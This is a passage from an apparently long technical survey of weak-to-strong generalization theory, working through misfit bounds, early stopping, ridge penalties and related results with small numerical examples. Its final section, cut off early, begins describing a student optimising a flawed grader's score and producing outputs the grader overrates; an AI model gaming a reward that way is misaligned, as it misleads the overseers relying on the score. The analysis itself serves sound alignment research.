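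The student can't reach every point. Developers often freeze a pretrained network and train only its last linear layer, so the points the student can reach form a flat subspace, like a sheet of paper in a room. Training on the teacher's labels moves the student to the point on the sheet nearest the teacher, called the projection of the teacher onto the sheet. The squared distance between the trained student and the teacher is the *misfit*.

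Suppose two houses have the same features, so the student must predict the same price for both. Each house is worth 4, in units of $100,000, but the teacher labels them 4 and 8. The student fits those labels best by predicting 6 for both. The teacher's mean squared error is (0² + 4²)/2 = 8, the student's is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, and the misfit between the two is also 4. The student's error is therefore the teacher's error minus the misfit.

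Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem assumes squared loss, a target that the student can represent, and a *convex* set of student functions, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. A linear layer on frozen features meets the last condition. Write f for the true values, g for the teacher's labels, s for the trained student and ‖·‖² for the mean square over inputs. Then

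$$\|s-f\|^2 \;\le\; \|g-f\|^2 - \|s-g\|^2$$

In words, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit.

The proof extends Pythagoras' theorem. Move the student a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. Because the set is convex, the student can represent this new point too. But s was already the closest such point to the teacher, so the move can't have brought the student any closer:

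$$\|s + t(f-s) - g\|^2 \ge \|s-g\|^2$$

Expanding the left side and dividing by t gives $2\langle f-s,\, s-g\rangle + t\|f-s\|^2 \ge 0$, where the angle brackets stand for the average product of two functions over the inputs. Letting t shrink to zero shows that $\langle f-s,\, s-g\rangle$ is not negative. The teacher's error can now be split at s:

$$\|f-g\|^2 = \|f-s\|^2 + \|s-g\|^2 + 2\langle f-s,\, s-g\rangle$$

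The last term is zero or positive, so dropping it gives the theorem. If the student's functions form a flat subspace, the lines from s to f and from s to g meet at a right angle and the last term is zero. The *gain* (the teacher's error minus the student's) then equals the misfit exactly.

Since the misfit is never negative, the student's total squared error can't exceed the teacher's under these assumptions, whether the teacher's errors are random or systematic. But a student that can represent the teacher's labels exactly will copy them, so both the misfit and the gain will be zero. The student improves on its teacher only because it can't represent some of the teacher's mistakes. Between two equally accurate teachers, the theorem therefore guarantees a larger improvement with the one whose labels the student fits worse.

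The guarantee covers only total error. In the example, the student was off by 2 on the second house, where the teacher was off by 4, but it was also off by 2 on the first house, which the teacher had priced correctly. The student spread the teacher's one mistake over both houses, so it amplified the error on one kind of example while reducing the total.

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on three datasets of molecular properties such as solubility. The student was a full-sized pretrained network with a new linear layer, and the teachers were much smaller networks with little pretraining. Each student's gain over its teacher tracked the misfit closely, but the bound did not hold exactly. On one dataset with eight teachers, the students' errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the bound, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit. The bound was still useful for choosing a teacher,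 because the teacher with the lowest predicted student error (0.90) produced the best student (actual error 1.07).

A second theorem in the paper allows for such discrepancies by adding a term for finite data and another that grows with the square root of ε, the lowest error the student could reach with true labels. If ε is 0.01, the second term is on the order of 0.1, which can easily exceed the gain.

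### When the student cannot represent the target

Now suppose the second house really is worth 8, so the teacher's labels of 4 and 8 are both right. The student still predicts 6 for each, so its error is 4 and the teacher's is 0. The misfit is 4, as before, but it is now the amount by which the student's error exceeds the teacher's.

Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations by having a two-layer network learn from an eight-layer one. The misfit then matched the student's loss in accuracy. The reversal also occurred with the larger network as the student when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the smaller network had learned better features. They conclude that a model's strength in this setting depends on the quality of its representation and not just on its size.

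One formula covers both versions of the house example. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider a student that projects the teacher's labels onto a flat subspace. Any function then splits into a part inside the student's space and a part outside it, at right angles to each other. Applied to the teacher's error e = g − f, the split separates the *transmitted error*, which the student takes over in full, from the error that the student filters out. Writing "in" and "out" for the two parts,

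$$\|s-f\|^2 = \|f_{\text{out}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2, \qquad \|g-f\|^2 = \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{gain} = \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 - \|f_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

The gain is the part of the teacher's error that the student can't represent, minus the part of the target that it can't represent. If both houses are worth 4, the gain is 4 − 0 = 4, and if they are worth 4 and 8, it is 0 − 4 = −4. The subtracted term, ‖f_out‖², is also the error the student would have after training on true labels, so the student does worse than its teacher overall whenever it filters out less error than that.

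The formula also shows why a teacher's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value to the student. Suppose one teacher has an error of 10, of which 9 lies outside the student's space, and another has an error of 3, all of it inside. The student would inherit an error of 1 from the first teacher and 3 from the second, so it should learn from the first, even though that teacher is less accurate. In a set of teachers that Li and Cai constructed to have structured errors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors pointed in all directions equally. Li and Cai leave open how often real teachers behave this way.

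The formula has an extra term if the student also shrinks its predictions towards zero, as ridge regression does. Teacher labels that are too far from zero can partly cancel this shrinkage, so some teacher errors help.

### The same labels, a gain or a loss

A developer without true labels can't tell the two versions of the house example apart, because the labels, the predictions and the misfit are the same in both. In the second version, the student does worse than the teacher even with true labels, so one could object that nobody would train it. Li and Cai built an example that avoids this objection.

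Each input has three independent features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The teacher's label is g₁ = 2u + z + v, and the student learns the part it can represent, 2u + z. In one world the true value is u/2 + v, and in the other it is −(u/2 + v). The features are independent with mean 0 and mean square 1, so the mean square of any linear combination is the sum of its squared coefficients.

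| | True value u/2 + v | True value −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher minus truth | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student minus truth | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |

In the world on the left, the teacher uses v correctly, so leaving it out increases the student's error. In the world on the right, the teacher gives v the wrong sign. Leaving v out there removes an error of 2v, which contributes 4 to the teacher's error, but adds 1 because the student misses that part of the target. In both worlds, a student trained on true labels would have an error of 1, well below the teacher's.

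To see what information is missing, rewrite the gain as

$$\text{gain} = \|g\|^2 - \|s\|^2 - 2\langle f,\, g-s\rangle$$

The first two terms depend only on the predictions, so they come to 6 − 5 = 1 in both worlds. The last term depends on the average product of the true value and g − s, the part of the teacher's labels that the student did not learn. Here g − s is v, and the average product is +1 in one world and −1 in the other, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in the first and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second. More unlabelled data would improve the estimate of the first two terms but not of the last. Without true labels, any method of deciding whether the student has gained will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

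The misfit theorem avoids this by assuming that the student can represent the target, which makes the last term zero. Bounds based on expansion also require an assumption about the true labels.

Adding a second teacher doesn't resolve this either. Developers often judge labellers by how far they agree, but agreement depends only on how their errors differ. If the true values all shifted by some amount and every teacher's errors shifted by the opposite amount, the labels would stay the same, so agreement can't expose an error that all the teachers share. Li and Cai's second teacher gives the label −2u + z − v. In one world the first teacher's gain is −1 and the second's is +3, and in the other world these values are swapped. The best training labels mix the two teachers with weights of 5/8 and 3/8, but which teacher should get the larger weight depends on the world. Equal weights raise the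 student's squared error by 0.25 over the best mixture in both worlds, and Li and Cai prove that no method without true labels can guarantee a smaller increase.

A few true labels can resolve this, because only one average is missing. To estimate it, the developer multiplies the true value by g − s for each example with a true label and takes the mean. In the three-feature example, this product is always positive (0.5 or 1.5) in one world and negative (−0.5 or −1.5) in the other, so one noiseless label is enough. With noisy labels, the number needed grows with the variance of the noise and with the inverse square of the gain, but doesn't depend on the number of features in the student's representation.

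Choosing weights for m teachers involves at most m − 1 unknown averages, and estimating them from n true labels adds error proportional to (m − 1)/n. In Li and Cai's simulations, getting the sign of every gain right nine times out of ten took about 100 true labels when all the comparisons were duplicates, whether there were 2 or 256. When the comparisons were independent, it took 175 labels for 2 comparisons and 749 for 256. All their experiments used synthetic data. The theory covers only squared loss and students that are linear in their labels, so it applies to fine-tuning a whole network only as an approximation.

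### Classification and students that are not convex

Language models usually learn classes or words, and their loss is cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, carried the misfit theorem over to this case. They used the fact that Pythagoras' inequality also holds for *Bregman divergences*, a family of measures that includes both squared distance and KL divergence. Each comes from a bowl-shaped function ψ and measures how far ψ at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another:

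$$D_\psi(x,y) = \psi(x) - \psi(y) - \langle \nabla\psi(y),\, x-y\rangle$$

With ψ(x) = x², this is the squared distance (x − y)². For classification, the theorem becomes

$$\mathrm{CE}(\text{truth},\text{student}) \le \mathrm{CE}(\text{truth},\text{teacher}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$$

where CE is the cross-entropy.

The order of the two models in the last term matters because the theorem applies to a student that minimises the divergence from student to teacher, whereas ordinary training minimises the divergence from teacher to student. The theorem also requires a convex set of functions, and standard classifiers don't form one. If two logistic classifiers use the same features, the average of their probabilities is generally not a logistic classifier on those features. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore build the student from a weighted average of k classifiers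 on the same frozen features. This adds an error of order √(c/k) for c classes, so halving it takes four times as many classifiers.

In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments, the smallest GPT-2 model taught three larger ones on four text datasets, with k set to 100. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students disagreed with the teacher more and had lower losses. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, whereas under the theorem it should be at least as large, apart from the error term. The researchers attribute much of this gap to targets that the students could not represent, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When they treated the predictions of the best student trained on true labels as the truth, gain and misfit matched much more closely. The theorem is about loss and doesn't guarantee an improvement in accuracy.

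Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can represent the target. In exchange, their inequality holds only on average over repeated training runs, and it has a leftover term. For squared loss it reads

$$\mathbb{E}\|s-f\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\|g-f\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|s-g\|^2 + 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s-f\|^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s-\bar g\|^2}$$

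Here ḡ is the average of all the teachers that could have led to this student. Teachers trained on different samples make somewhat different mistakes, and several of them might produce the same student. If the student matches their average, the leftover term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Averaging cancels the mistakes that vary between teachers and leaves those they all share. This explains how a student corrects a teacher's accidental errors, but gives no reason to expect the student to correct a bias common to every teacher of that type.

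The experiments fit this reading. Xu and colleagues trained several teachers on separate portions of the data and gave the student their averaged predictions. The student's loss fell, mostly because its variance fell, but bias made up most of the loss.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a student can come to match the average teacher in a ridge-regression example where the student is very wide and has fewer labels than input dimensions. With half as many labels as dimensions, the gain is half the variance among teachers. However, the example favours the student because, as the number of dimensions grows, the teachers' shared predictions become vanishingly small compared with their individual noise, so a student that learns only part of its teacher's predictions loses almost nothing useful.

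Their analysis also suggests a change to the training loss. Ordinary cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the student's probabilities and weights it by the teacher's, and *reverse cross-entropy* swaps the two roles. Suppose the teacher gives one class 60% and the other 40%. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also answers 60% and 40%. If the student gives the first class probability p, the reverse version is

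$$-p\log 0.6 - (1-p)\log 0.4 \approx 0.51p + 0.92(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p is 1. Reverse cross-entropy therefore rewards a student for rounding to the teacher's preferred answer, however slight the preference. The reverse KL divergence that Mulgund and Pabbaraju use has an additional term for the student's entropy, which brings the best answer back to 60% and 40%.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with two classes, moving all the labels towards 50% doesn't change which student is best under reverse cross-entropy. When they shrank the labels' distance from 50% to a thousandth of its original size, students trained with the reverse loss stayed accurate, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy became much less accurate. With the teachers' original labels, the results were more mixed. Reverse cross-entropy gave higher accuracy than the ordinary loss for all six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen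 models on one dataset of human preferences, but lower accuracy for five of the six on a dataset about harmlessness. Applying the reverse loss only to the labels on which the teacher was least confident beat ordinary cross-entropy in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.03 and 3.17 percentage points.

Like the rounding student in the two-group example, a student trained with reverse cross-entropy benefits only where the teacher leans towards the right answer.

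### Blind spots

A teacher may lack a feature that the student has. Suppose a house's price is 3a + 2b, where a is its size and b is its age, each coded as +1 or −1 and unrelated to the other. The teacher has no information about age, so the best label it can give is 3a. The student has both features and can represent 3a exactly, so it learns to copy the label and ignore age. Its mean squared error is 4, the same as the teacher's, though it would have been zero with true labels. The performance gap recovered is therefore zero, and more of the teacher's labels won't raise it.

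This is the worst case in Li and Cai's formula, because the teacher's whole error lies inside the student's space. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for linear regression. With unlimited data, training on labels from the best possible teacher of a given type produces the same student as training on true labels only if the teacher can represent every part of the target that the student can. Otherwise, the student is left with an error proportional to the squared size of the part that only the student can represent. For the same reason, a large model trained on essay-quality labels from a smaller model that can't check facts may learn to ignore factual accuracy when judging quality, even if it could have checked the facts itself.

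A stronger student makes this problem worse in one respect. Each feature that the student has and the teacher lacks could lower the student's error if it trained on true labels, but doesn't when it trains on the teacher's labels. As the student gains such features, the gap between its actual error and the error it could have reached grows.

Wu and colleagues also consider a teacher whose errors come from training on a finite, noisy sample. They sort the directions in the student's space by how quickly the student learns them. Their bound includes the teacher's error in full in the directions the student has learned, but multiplies it by a factor of order δ² in those it hasn't yet learned, where δ is a number below one half that helps set the boundary between the two groups. When δ is 0.1, about 4% of the teacher's error in the directions not yet learned remains in the bound.

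The student can outperform its teacher if the target lies in a few directions that the student learns early and the teacher's noise is spread over many others. Wu and colleagues prove that the student will do so for targets of this kind if it has enough of the teacher's labels and both models can represent every relevant feature. Requiring both models to represent every relevant feature rules out blind spots, so the guarantee covers only the teacher's noise.

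### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

Some biased teachers have all the relevant features but use them badly. A heavily regularised model, for example, may detect each effect but underestimate its size. If the student can represent these underestimates, it will copy them too. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proposes a way to learn from such a teacher without copying its bias.

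Their method needs some *source data* with true labels, along with the unlabelled inputs on which the student has to perform well. The teacher is a procedure that can be fitted to new data, such as a regression method with a fixed setting. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the student's errors on the source data by comparing its predictions with the true labels.
2. Fit the teacher to those errors.
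3. Use the fitted teacher to estimate the student's errors on the unlabelled inputs, and correct the student accordingly.

Suppose the true value is 10 and the teacher always returns half of whatever it is fitted to. A student that matches the teacher's labels predicts 5, no matter how many labels it gets. Under the proposed method, a student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 5, so the student moves to 5. The teacher then estimates the remaining error of 5 as 2.5, so the student moves to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10. The teacher is as biased as before, but its corrections reach zero only when the student's error does.

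Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a sharp difference between the two methods for kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of regression that penalises complicated functions. The teacher's penalty is fixed at too high a level, and the developer can adjust the student's. They construct problems in which matching the teacher leaves an error above a fixed constant, whatever the sample size and the student's penalty. With a suitable student penalty, the error of their own method shrinks as the number n of source examples grows, in proportion to

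$$n^{-2\beta/(2\alpha+1)}$$

The exponents α and β describe how quickly successive features lose importance in the source data and in the unlabelled inputs. If the two datasets are alike and both exponents are 1, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), so eight times as much data cuts it to a quarter. Yamamoto and Wainwright also show that no method using the same data can shrink the error at a faster rate in the worst case. In simulations with neural-network students, matching again levelled off at a higher error while the new method kept improving.

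This is consistent with the misfit theorem, which guarantees that the matching student is no worse than its teacher. The student can meet that guarantee and still keep a large, constant error.

The need for true labels limits where the method applies. For the million lines of code in Burns and colleagues' example, no reviewer could identify the student's errors. A developer who has true labels for shorter programs could use those as source data. The theory allows these inputs to differ from the longer ones, but it assumes that inputs relate to true labels in the same way in both sets. The developer must also be able to refit the teacher, which is impossible if only a fixed set of its labels remains. The theorem shows that a biased teacher need not do lasting harm, but it doesn't show that the teacher adds anything to the true labels, because the limit on the rate applies to every method that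 uses the source data, including those with no teacher.

The method also doesn't correct errors that depend on information the teacher lacks. In the house example, the student's remaining error depends only on age. A teacher without information about age would estimate that error as zero, and the corrections would stop. Yamamoto and Wainwright's theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the teacher and the student have the same kernel, and so the same features.

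## Theory: how training time, data and model size decide whether errors are learned

The projection results apply to a student that trains to the end on unlimited labels. Such a student copies every teacher error it can represent. Real students stop sooner and see fewer examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reduces a model's disagreement with the labels in small steps, and it removes some kinds of disagreement much faster than others. A student can therefore be more accurate than its teacher partway through training but no better by the end.

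### Early, middle and late in training

Suppose a linear student has two unrelated features, x₁ with variance 1 and x₂ with variance 0.01. The true value is x₁ and the teacher's label is x₁ + 5x₂, so the teacher's mean squared error is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. The student's coefficients start at zero. Each step of gradient descent closes part of the gap between a coefficient and the teacher's, in proportion to the feature's variance, because a feature that barely varies has little effect on the loss. With a step size of 0.5, a step closes 50% of the gap for x₁ and 0.5% for x₂. After k steps the student's error is

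$$0.25^k + 0.25\,(1-0.995^k)^2$$

The first term is the signal that the student hasn't learned yet, and the second is the teacher's error that it has.

| | Step 2 | Step 7 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the signal learned | 75% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Share of the teacher's error learned | 1% | 3.4% | 99.3% |
| Squared disagreement with the teacher | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.00001 |
| Student's squared error | 0.063 | 0.0004 | 0.247 |

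The student is most accurate at step 7, when its error is about 700 times smaller than the teacher's. Its disagreement with the teacher keeps falling after that, so a developer can't identify the most accurate step from the training loss alone and needs some true labels.

### How much stopping early can help

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to simple neural networks. A random feature network has a first layer whose random weights stay fixed and a second layer whose weights are trained. The teacher has few first-layer units but unlimited true labels, so all its error comes from having too few units. The student has infinitely many first-layer units and could copy the teacher exactly.

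The student's possible outputs again split into directions, each with its own learning speed λ. After training for time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of what the teacher's labels contain in that direction. Medvedev and colleagues assume the true function lies entirely in a few fast directions. A teacher with few random units can't isolate those directions, so its best fit also includes slow ones, which the student hasn't learned when training stops.

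They measure both errors on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. If the teacher's error is L, stopping training at the right time reduces the student's error to roughly L² in a linear version of the network. For networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, they prove an exponent of 1.49, assuming the random features behave like Gaussian ones. In simulations, the fitted exponents were 2.03 and 1.85.

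The square arises because a limited teacher's prediction is a projection of the true function, so the part that lies along the truth is only 1 − L times its correct size. This shortfall contributes L² to the teacher's error, and stray patterns unrelated to the truth contribute the other L − L². If L is 0.1, the shortfall accounts for 0.01 and the stray patterns for 0.09. A student that filters out every stray pattern still has the shortfall, so its error is 0.01.

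Medvedev and colleagues prove that no stopping time can do much better than this:

$$L_{\text{student}} \ge \tfrac14\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2 \ge \tfrac34 L^2$$

If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's error is at least 0.009. If the teacher has barely learned anything and its error is 0.9, the student's error is at least 0.65. Training a chain of students, each on the labels of the one before, doesn't remove the limit, because a slightly weaker bound (0.47 for the teacher with an error of 0.9) holds for every student in the chain. These limits apply to random feature networks with a teacher that is as good as its units allow, and may not hold for networks that learn their own features.

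*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in ReLU networks, the student's error can be as small as the square of the teacher's, up to a constant factor. The inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions. Functions on a sphere split into components of different *degree*. Components of higher degree vary faster, like higher frequencies in a sound, and take the student longer to learn. A teacher needs more than about d² units to learn a function of degree 2, and more than about d⁴ for degree 4.

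If the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d⁵ units and an error of order d⁻³, the outcome depends on the highest degree the student has had time to learn.

| Student stops after learning | Order of the student's error |
|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 1 |
| Degree 2 | d⁻⁶ (the teacher's error squared) |
| Degree 4 | d⁻⁵ |
| Degree 6 or higher | d⁻³ (no improvement) |

The window is wide because the student takes about d² times longer to learn degree 4 than degree 2. If the teacher has too few units to learn the target, there is no window, and neither model's error shrinks as d grows, no matter when the student stops training.

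Targets that mix degrees are harder. Oliveira and Paquette add to the example a faint component of degree 4 that makes up a share of order d⁻⁵ of the target. The student now has to train long enough to learn this component, and by then it has copied some of the teacher's errors, so its best possible error is of order d⁻⁵ instead of d⁻⁶. If the teacher has only d³ units and the faint component is larger, of order 1/d, the teacher misses that component almost completely. No stopping time then improves the student's error by more than a constant factor, because early stopping can remove errors the teacher added but can't restore a component it missed.

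The derivation depends on an unproved assumption that the formulas match real random features, though they agree closely with simulations.

### Regularising the student more than the teacher

A penalty on large coefficients can have the same effect as early stopping. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression on features with equal variance. The teacher learns d coefficients from n noisy labels. Its best penalty is σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance and the signal's variance is scaled to 1. The student can beat the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is smaller than this.

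A teacher with too small a penalty fits some of the noise, which makes its coefficients too large on average. The student's penalty shrinks them. With 500 features, 2,000 labels for each model and noise as strong as the signal, Moniri and Hassani's formulas give a teacher with no penalty an error of 0.33, not counting noise in the test labels, and the best student about 0.26. With the best penalty, 0.25, the teacher's error would have been 0.24, so here the student only makes up for a mistake in training the teacher.

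If the teacher's penalty is already at or above the best value, shrinking its coefficients further doesn't help, so no student penalty lets the student outperform the teacher. A student with fewer examples than features also loses part of the signal. It can outperform the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is far enough below the best value and the student's penalty is between two limits.

Pretraining can also help the student. In a second model, the student's penalty is lighter in a direction it learned during pretraining. If that direction is close enough to the true one, the student can beat even a teacher with the best penalty.

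In a third model, the student starts with a skill that its teacher lacks, unlike the student in the house-price example. Moniri and Hassani give the example of conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes both vocabulary and logical reasoning. Vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the task, while reasoning is hard to learn but useful everywhere. The teacher has learned only the vocabulary. A student that can already reason picks up the vocabulary after a single gradient step on the teacher's labels and keeps its ability to reason. Training would have to continue for some time to erase that ability. The theorem covers only the single step and shows that the student's weights respond to both skills. It doesn't show that the student's answers are more accurate.

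### Benign and harmful overfitting

In these models the student improves by not fitting some of the labels. But *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that a student can fit every wrong label and still be more accurate than its teacher. The study uses artificial images made of three patches, two with signals of the class and one with noise. Some signals are easy, like a dog's face, and others are hard, like its tail. Each hard signal comes in two opposite versions that indicate the same class, so they cancel out in a linear model. The linear teacher is therefore nearly always right when an image contains an easy signal, and guesses when it contains only hard ones.

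The student is a small nonlinear network that can learn both versions. It learns the hard signals from images that also contain an easy one, because the teacher labels those images correctly. Wrong labels on the hard-only images do little to prevent this, because the teacher's guesses there are wrong only half the time, so the effects of the right and wrong labels roughly cancel.

With few examples, the student fits the wrong labels by memorising the noise patch of each image. Whether this does any harm depends on the number of examples n. The student learns the hard signals if n exceeds a constant times

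$$\frac{\sigma^4 d}{p^2\,\|\nu\|^4}$$

where σ is the noise level, d the number of values in a patch, p the share of images with both kinds of signal and ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signal. Above this threshold the overfitting is *benign*: the memorised noise doesn't recur in new images, and the student classifies nearly all of them correctly. Below a similar threshold it is *harmful*, and the student's error stays at or above 12% of the share of hard-only images. If the hard signal is half as strong, the student needs 16 times as many examples.

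With far more examples, the student learns the signals before it memorises anything. Oh and colleagues prove that, at an early stopping point, the student gives the true label for every training image, including those the teacher mislabelled. They did not prove what happens if training continues, but in their simulations accuracy fell again. By then the wrong labels produce most of the remaining loss, so further training fits them at the expense of the hard signals.

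All three outcomes appeared with a teacher that was 85.1% accurate. A student with 75 examples was about as accurate as the teacher, and one with 2,000 examples surpassed it. With 20,000 examples, the student became almost perfect and then got worse. A test on altered pictures of handwritten digits gave less clear results. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than the teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This rise and fall fits the theory, but the student's accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points across only five runs.

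### Too few labels and too many

The students so far had some advantage, such as a better architecture, a stronger penalty or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies whether a student without any of these can still beat its teacher. In the first case, both models use the same p features and the same training rule, run to completion with no penalty. When a model has fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the labels exactly, and the rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The teacher trains on n noisy labels, with n below p, and the student trains on m labels from the teacher.

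Suppose two features have standard deviations of 3 and 1. The true coefficients are (1, 0) and the teacher's are (1, 1), so the teacher's error is 1. The student's only example has the input (3, 1), which the teacher labels 4. The student needs coefficients a and b with 3a + b = 4, and the smallest solution is (1.2, 0.4). Its error is 9 × 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.52, about half the teacher's. With a second example, the student would have two equations and would recover the teacher's coefficients exactly.

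The student happened to get a favorable input, though. With (1, 3), its error would have been 4.7, and the average over all inputs is 2.5. In this example, no number of labels helps on average, because one is too few and two are enough for the student to copy the teacher. With hundreds of features, the student can have enough labels to do better on average but too few to copy the teacher.

In the general case, Zeinalpour and Najafi show that the student keeps some share of the teacher's coefficient in each direction. These shares add up to m on average and are larger in directions with higher variance. If all directions have the same variance, the student keeps the same share of signal and error and can't improve on the teacher, which is why Moniri and Hassani's student needed a penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore use decreasing variances, with the i-th equal to i^(−α). They simulated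 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 labels.

| Decay rate α | Noise variance | Number of labels, below 400, at which the student beats the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | above about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | every number shown |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | above about 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | up to 2, and above about 29 |

As the number of labels approaches 400, the gain always shrinks to zero, because the student can then reproduce the teacher. The rule that an intermediate number is needed holds only sometimes at the low end of the range. In the second row there is no lower limit, because the teacher's labels are so noisy that almost any filtering helps. In the last row the student does well with one or two labels, badly with ten and well again with thirty.

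The theory explains part of this pattern for very large p. If α is at most 2, it is enough for the number of labels to be any fixed fraction of p. If α is between 2 and about 2.4, that fraction must exceed a threshold, which is about 8.4% in the simulated problem with α = 2.2. For α in that range and low noise, no fixed number of labels is enough as the number of features grows.

### The scarcer resource

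In their second case, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more random features than the teacher and remove the label noise, so the teacher's only error comes from having too few features. The number of teacher-labelled examples and the student's number of features, called its *width*, can now each limit how closely the student copies the teacher. If both exceed p, the student copies the teacher exactly. Otherwise, the smaller of the two is the *scarcer resource*, and it determines how much of the teacher's prediction the student learns. It must be large enough for the student to learn the signal but small enough to prevent it from learning much of the error. Increasing the other resource only reduces the random variation in what the student learns.

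One of their simulated problems has 400 input dimensions, of which 20 carry the signal, and a teacher with 16 features. Their formulas give these ranges:

| Held fixed | Student beats the teacher with |
|---|---|
| 320 student features | 45 to 143 labels, or more than about 650 |
| 200 labels | 25 to 95 student features, or more than 430 |

In the first row, the student has 320 features. Up to 320 labels, labels are scarcer than width, and the student does worse than its teacher once it has more than 143. Past 320 labels, width is scarcer. The student's features already filter out enough of the teacher's error that extra labels help, and it is ahead again at about 650. It does worst near 320 labels, where it has just enough features to fit every label and small chance variations in the data change its coefficients greatly. The second row shows the same pattern with labels and width swapped.

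When a student's accuracy falls as a developer adds teacher labels, adding many more may still help, because the student may have reached the crossover. But if the student has more features than p, training it on more than p labels only makes it a copy of the teacher.

The student always needs more features than the teacher in this second case, but not in the first, where it can filter out label noise. Both cases are linear, but Zeinalpour and Najafi point to distillation experiments in which language models also lost their advantage as the number of teacher labels increased.

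### Systematic errors that the student learns early

Most of these gains come from removing errors that vary from one teacher to the next. Such errors are spread over many directions, most of which the student learns slowly, but a systematic error may lie in a single direction that the student learns quickly. Suppose a teacher scores essays by quality but adds points for length, and length varies as much as quality does.

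The next table uses the earlier two-feature example to show what happens in this case. The teacher's error stays at 0.25 but moves to directions with different variances, while the signal's direction still has a variance of 1.

| Variance of the error's direction | Student's error at step 2 | At step 7 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.0004 | 0.247 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
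| 2 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the two variances are equal, the student learns quality and length at the same rate. Even stopping training at the best possible point leaves an error of 0.20, part of which is quality the student hasn't learned yet. If length varies twice as much as quality, the student learns the whole bias in its first step and is never better than its teacher.

Stopping early can amplify such a bias. In the last row, after one step, the student has learned all of the teacher's preference for length but only half of its response to quality. The student therefore gives length twice as much weight relative to quality as the teacher does. If the developer uses the scores only to rank essays, this relative weight matters and the overall scale of the scores doesn't.

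A ridge penalty or a smaller training set doesn't solve the problem, because both also suppress low-variance directions the most, whether those directions hold signal or error. With unlimited examples, a ridge penalty of c keeps a share λ/(λ + c) of what the teacher's labels contain in a direction with variance λ. For c = 0.1, that share is 91% when the variance is 1 and 9% when it is 0.01.

The theorems' assumptions exclude this case. Medvedev and colleagues assume that the teacher's features are random, which lets them show that most of its error lies in directions the student learns slowly. In Oh and colleagues' model, the teacher guesses on hard images instead of preferring the wrong class. Where the models do include systematic errors, the student doesn't correct them. In Moniri and Hassani's model, it can't undo the underestimates of an over-penalised teacher, and in Oliveira and Paquette's,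 it can't recover the component that the smaller teacher misses.

However, the order in which a student learns depends on its features, which pretraining can change. A student whose features respond strongly to quality and weakly to length would be in the first row of the table, and stopping early would remove nearly all of the same teacher's bias.

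## Theory: what happens when a model optimises a flawed score

The students discussed so far all learned from fixed labels. A student trained on a grader's scores instead learns to produce outputs that score highly. Some score highly because they are good and others because the grader overrates them, so the student produces more of both. Whether its true reward rises or falls depends on which kind dominates among the highest-scoring outputs.

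### Independent, normally distributed errors

Suppose the grader's score U is the true reward V plus an error E, where V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_E². How much true reward should a developer expect from an output with score u?

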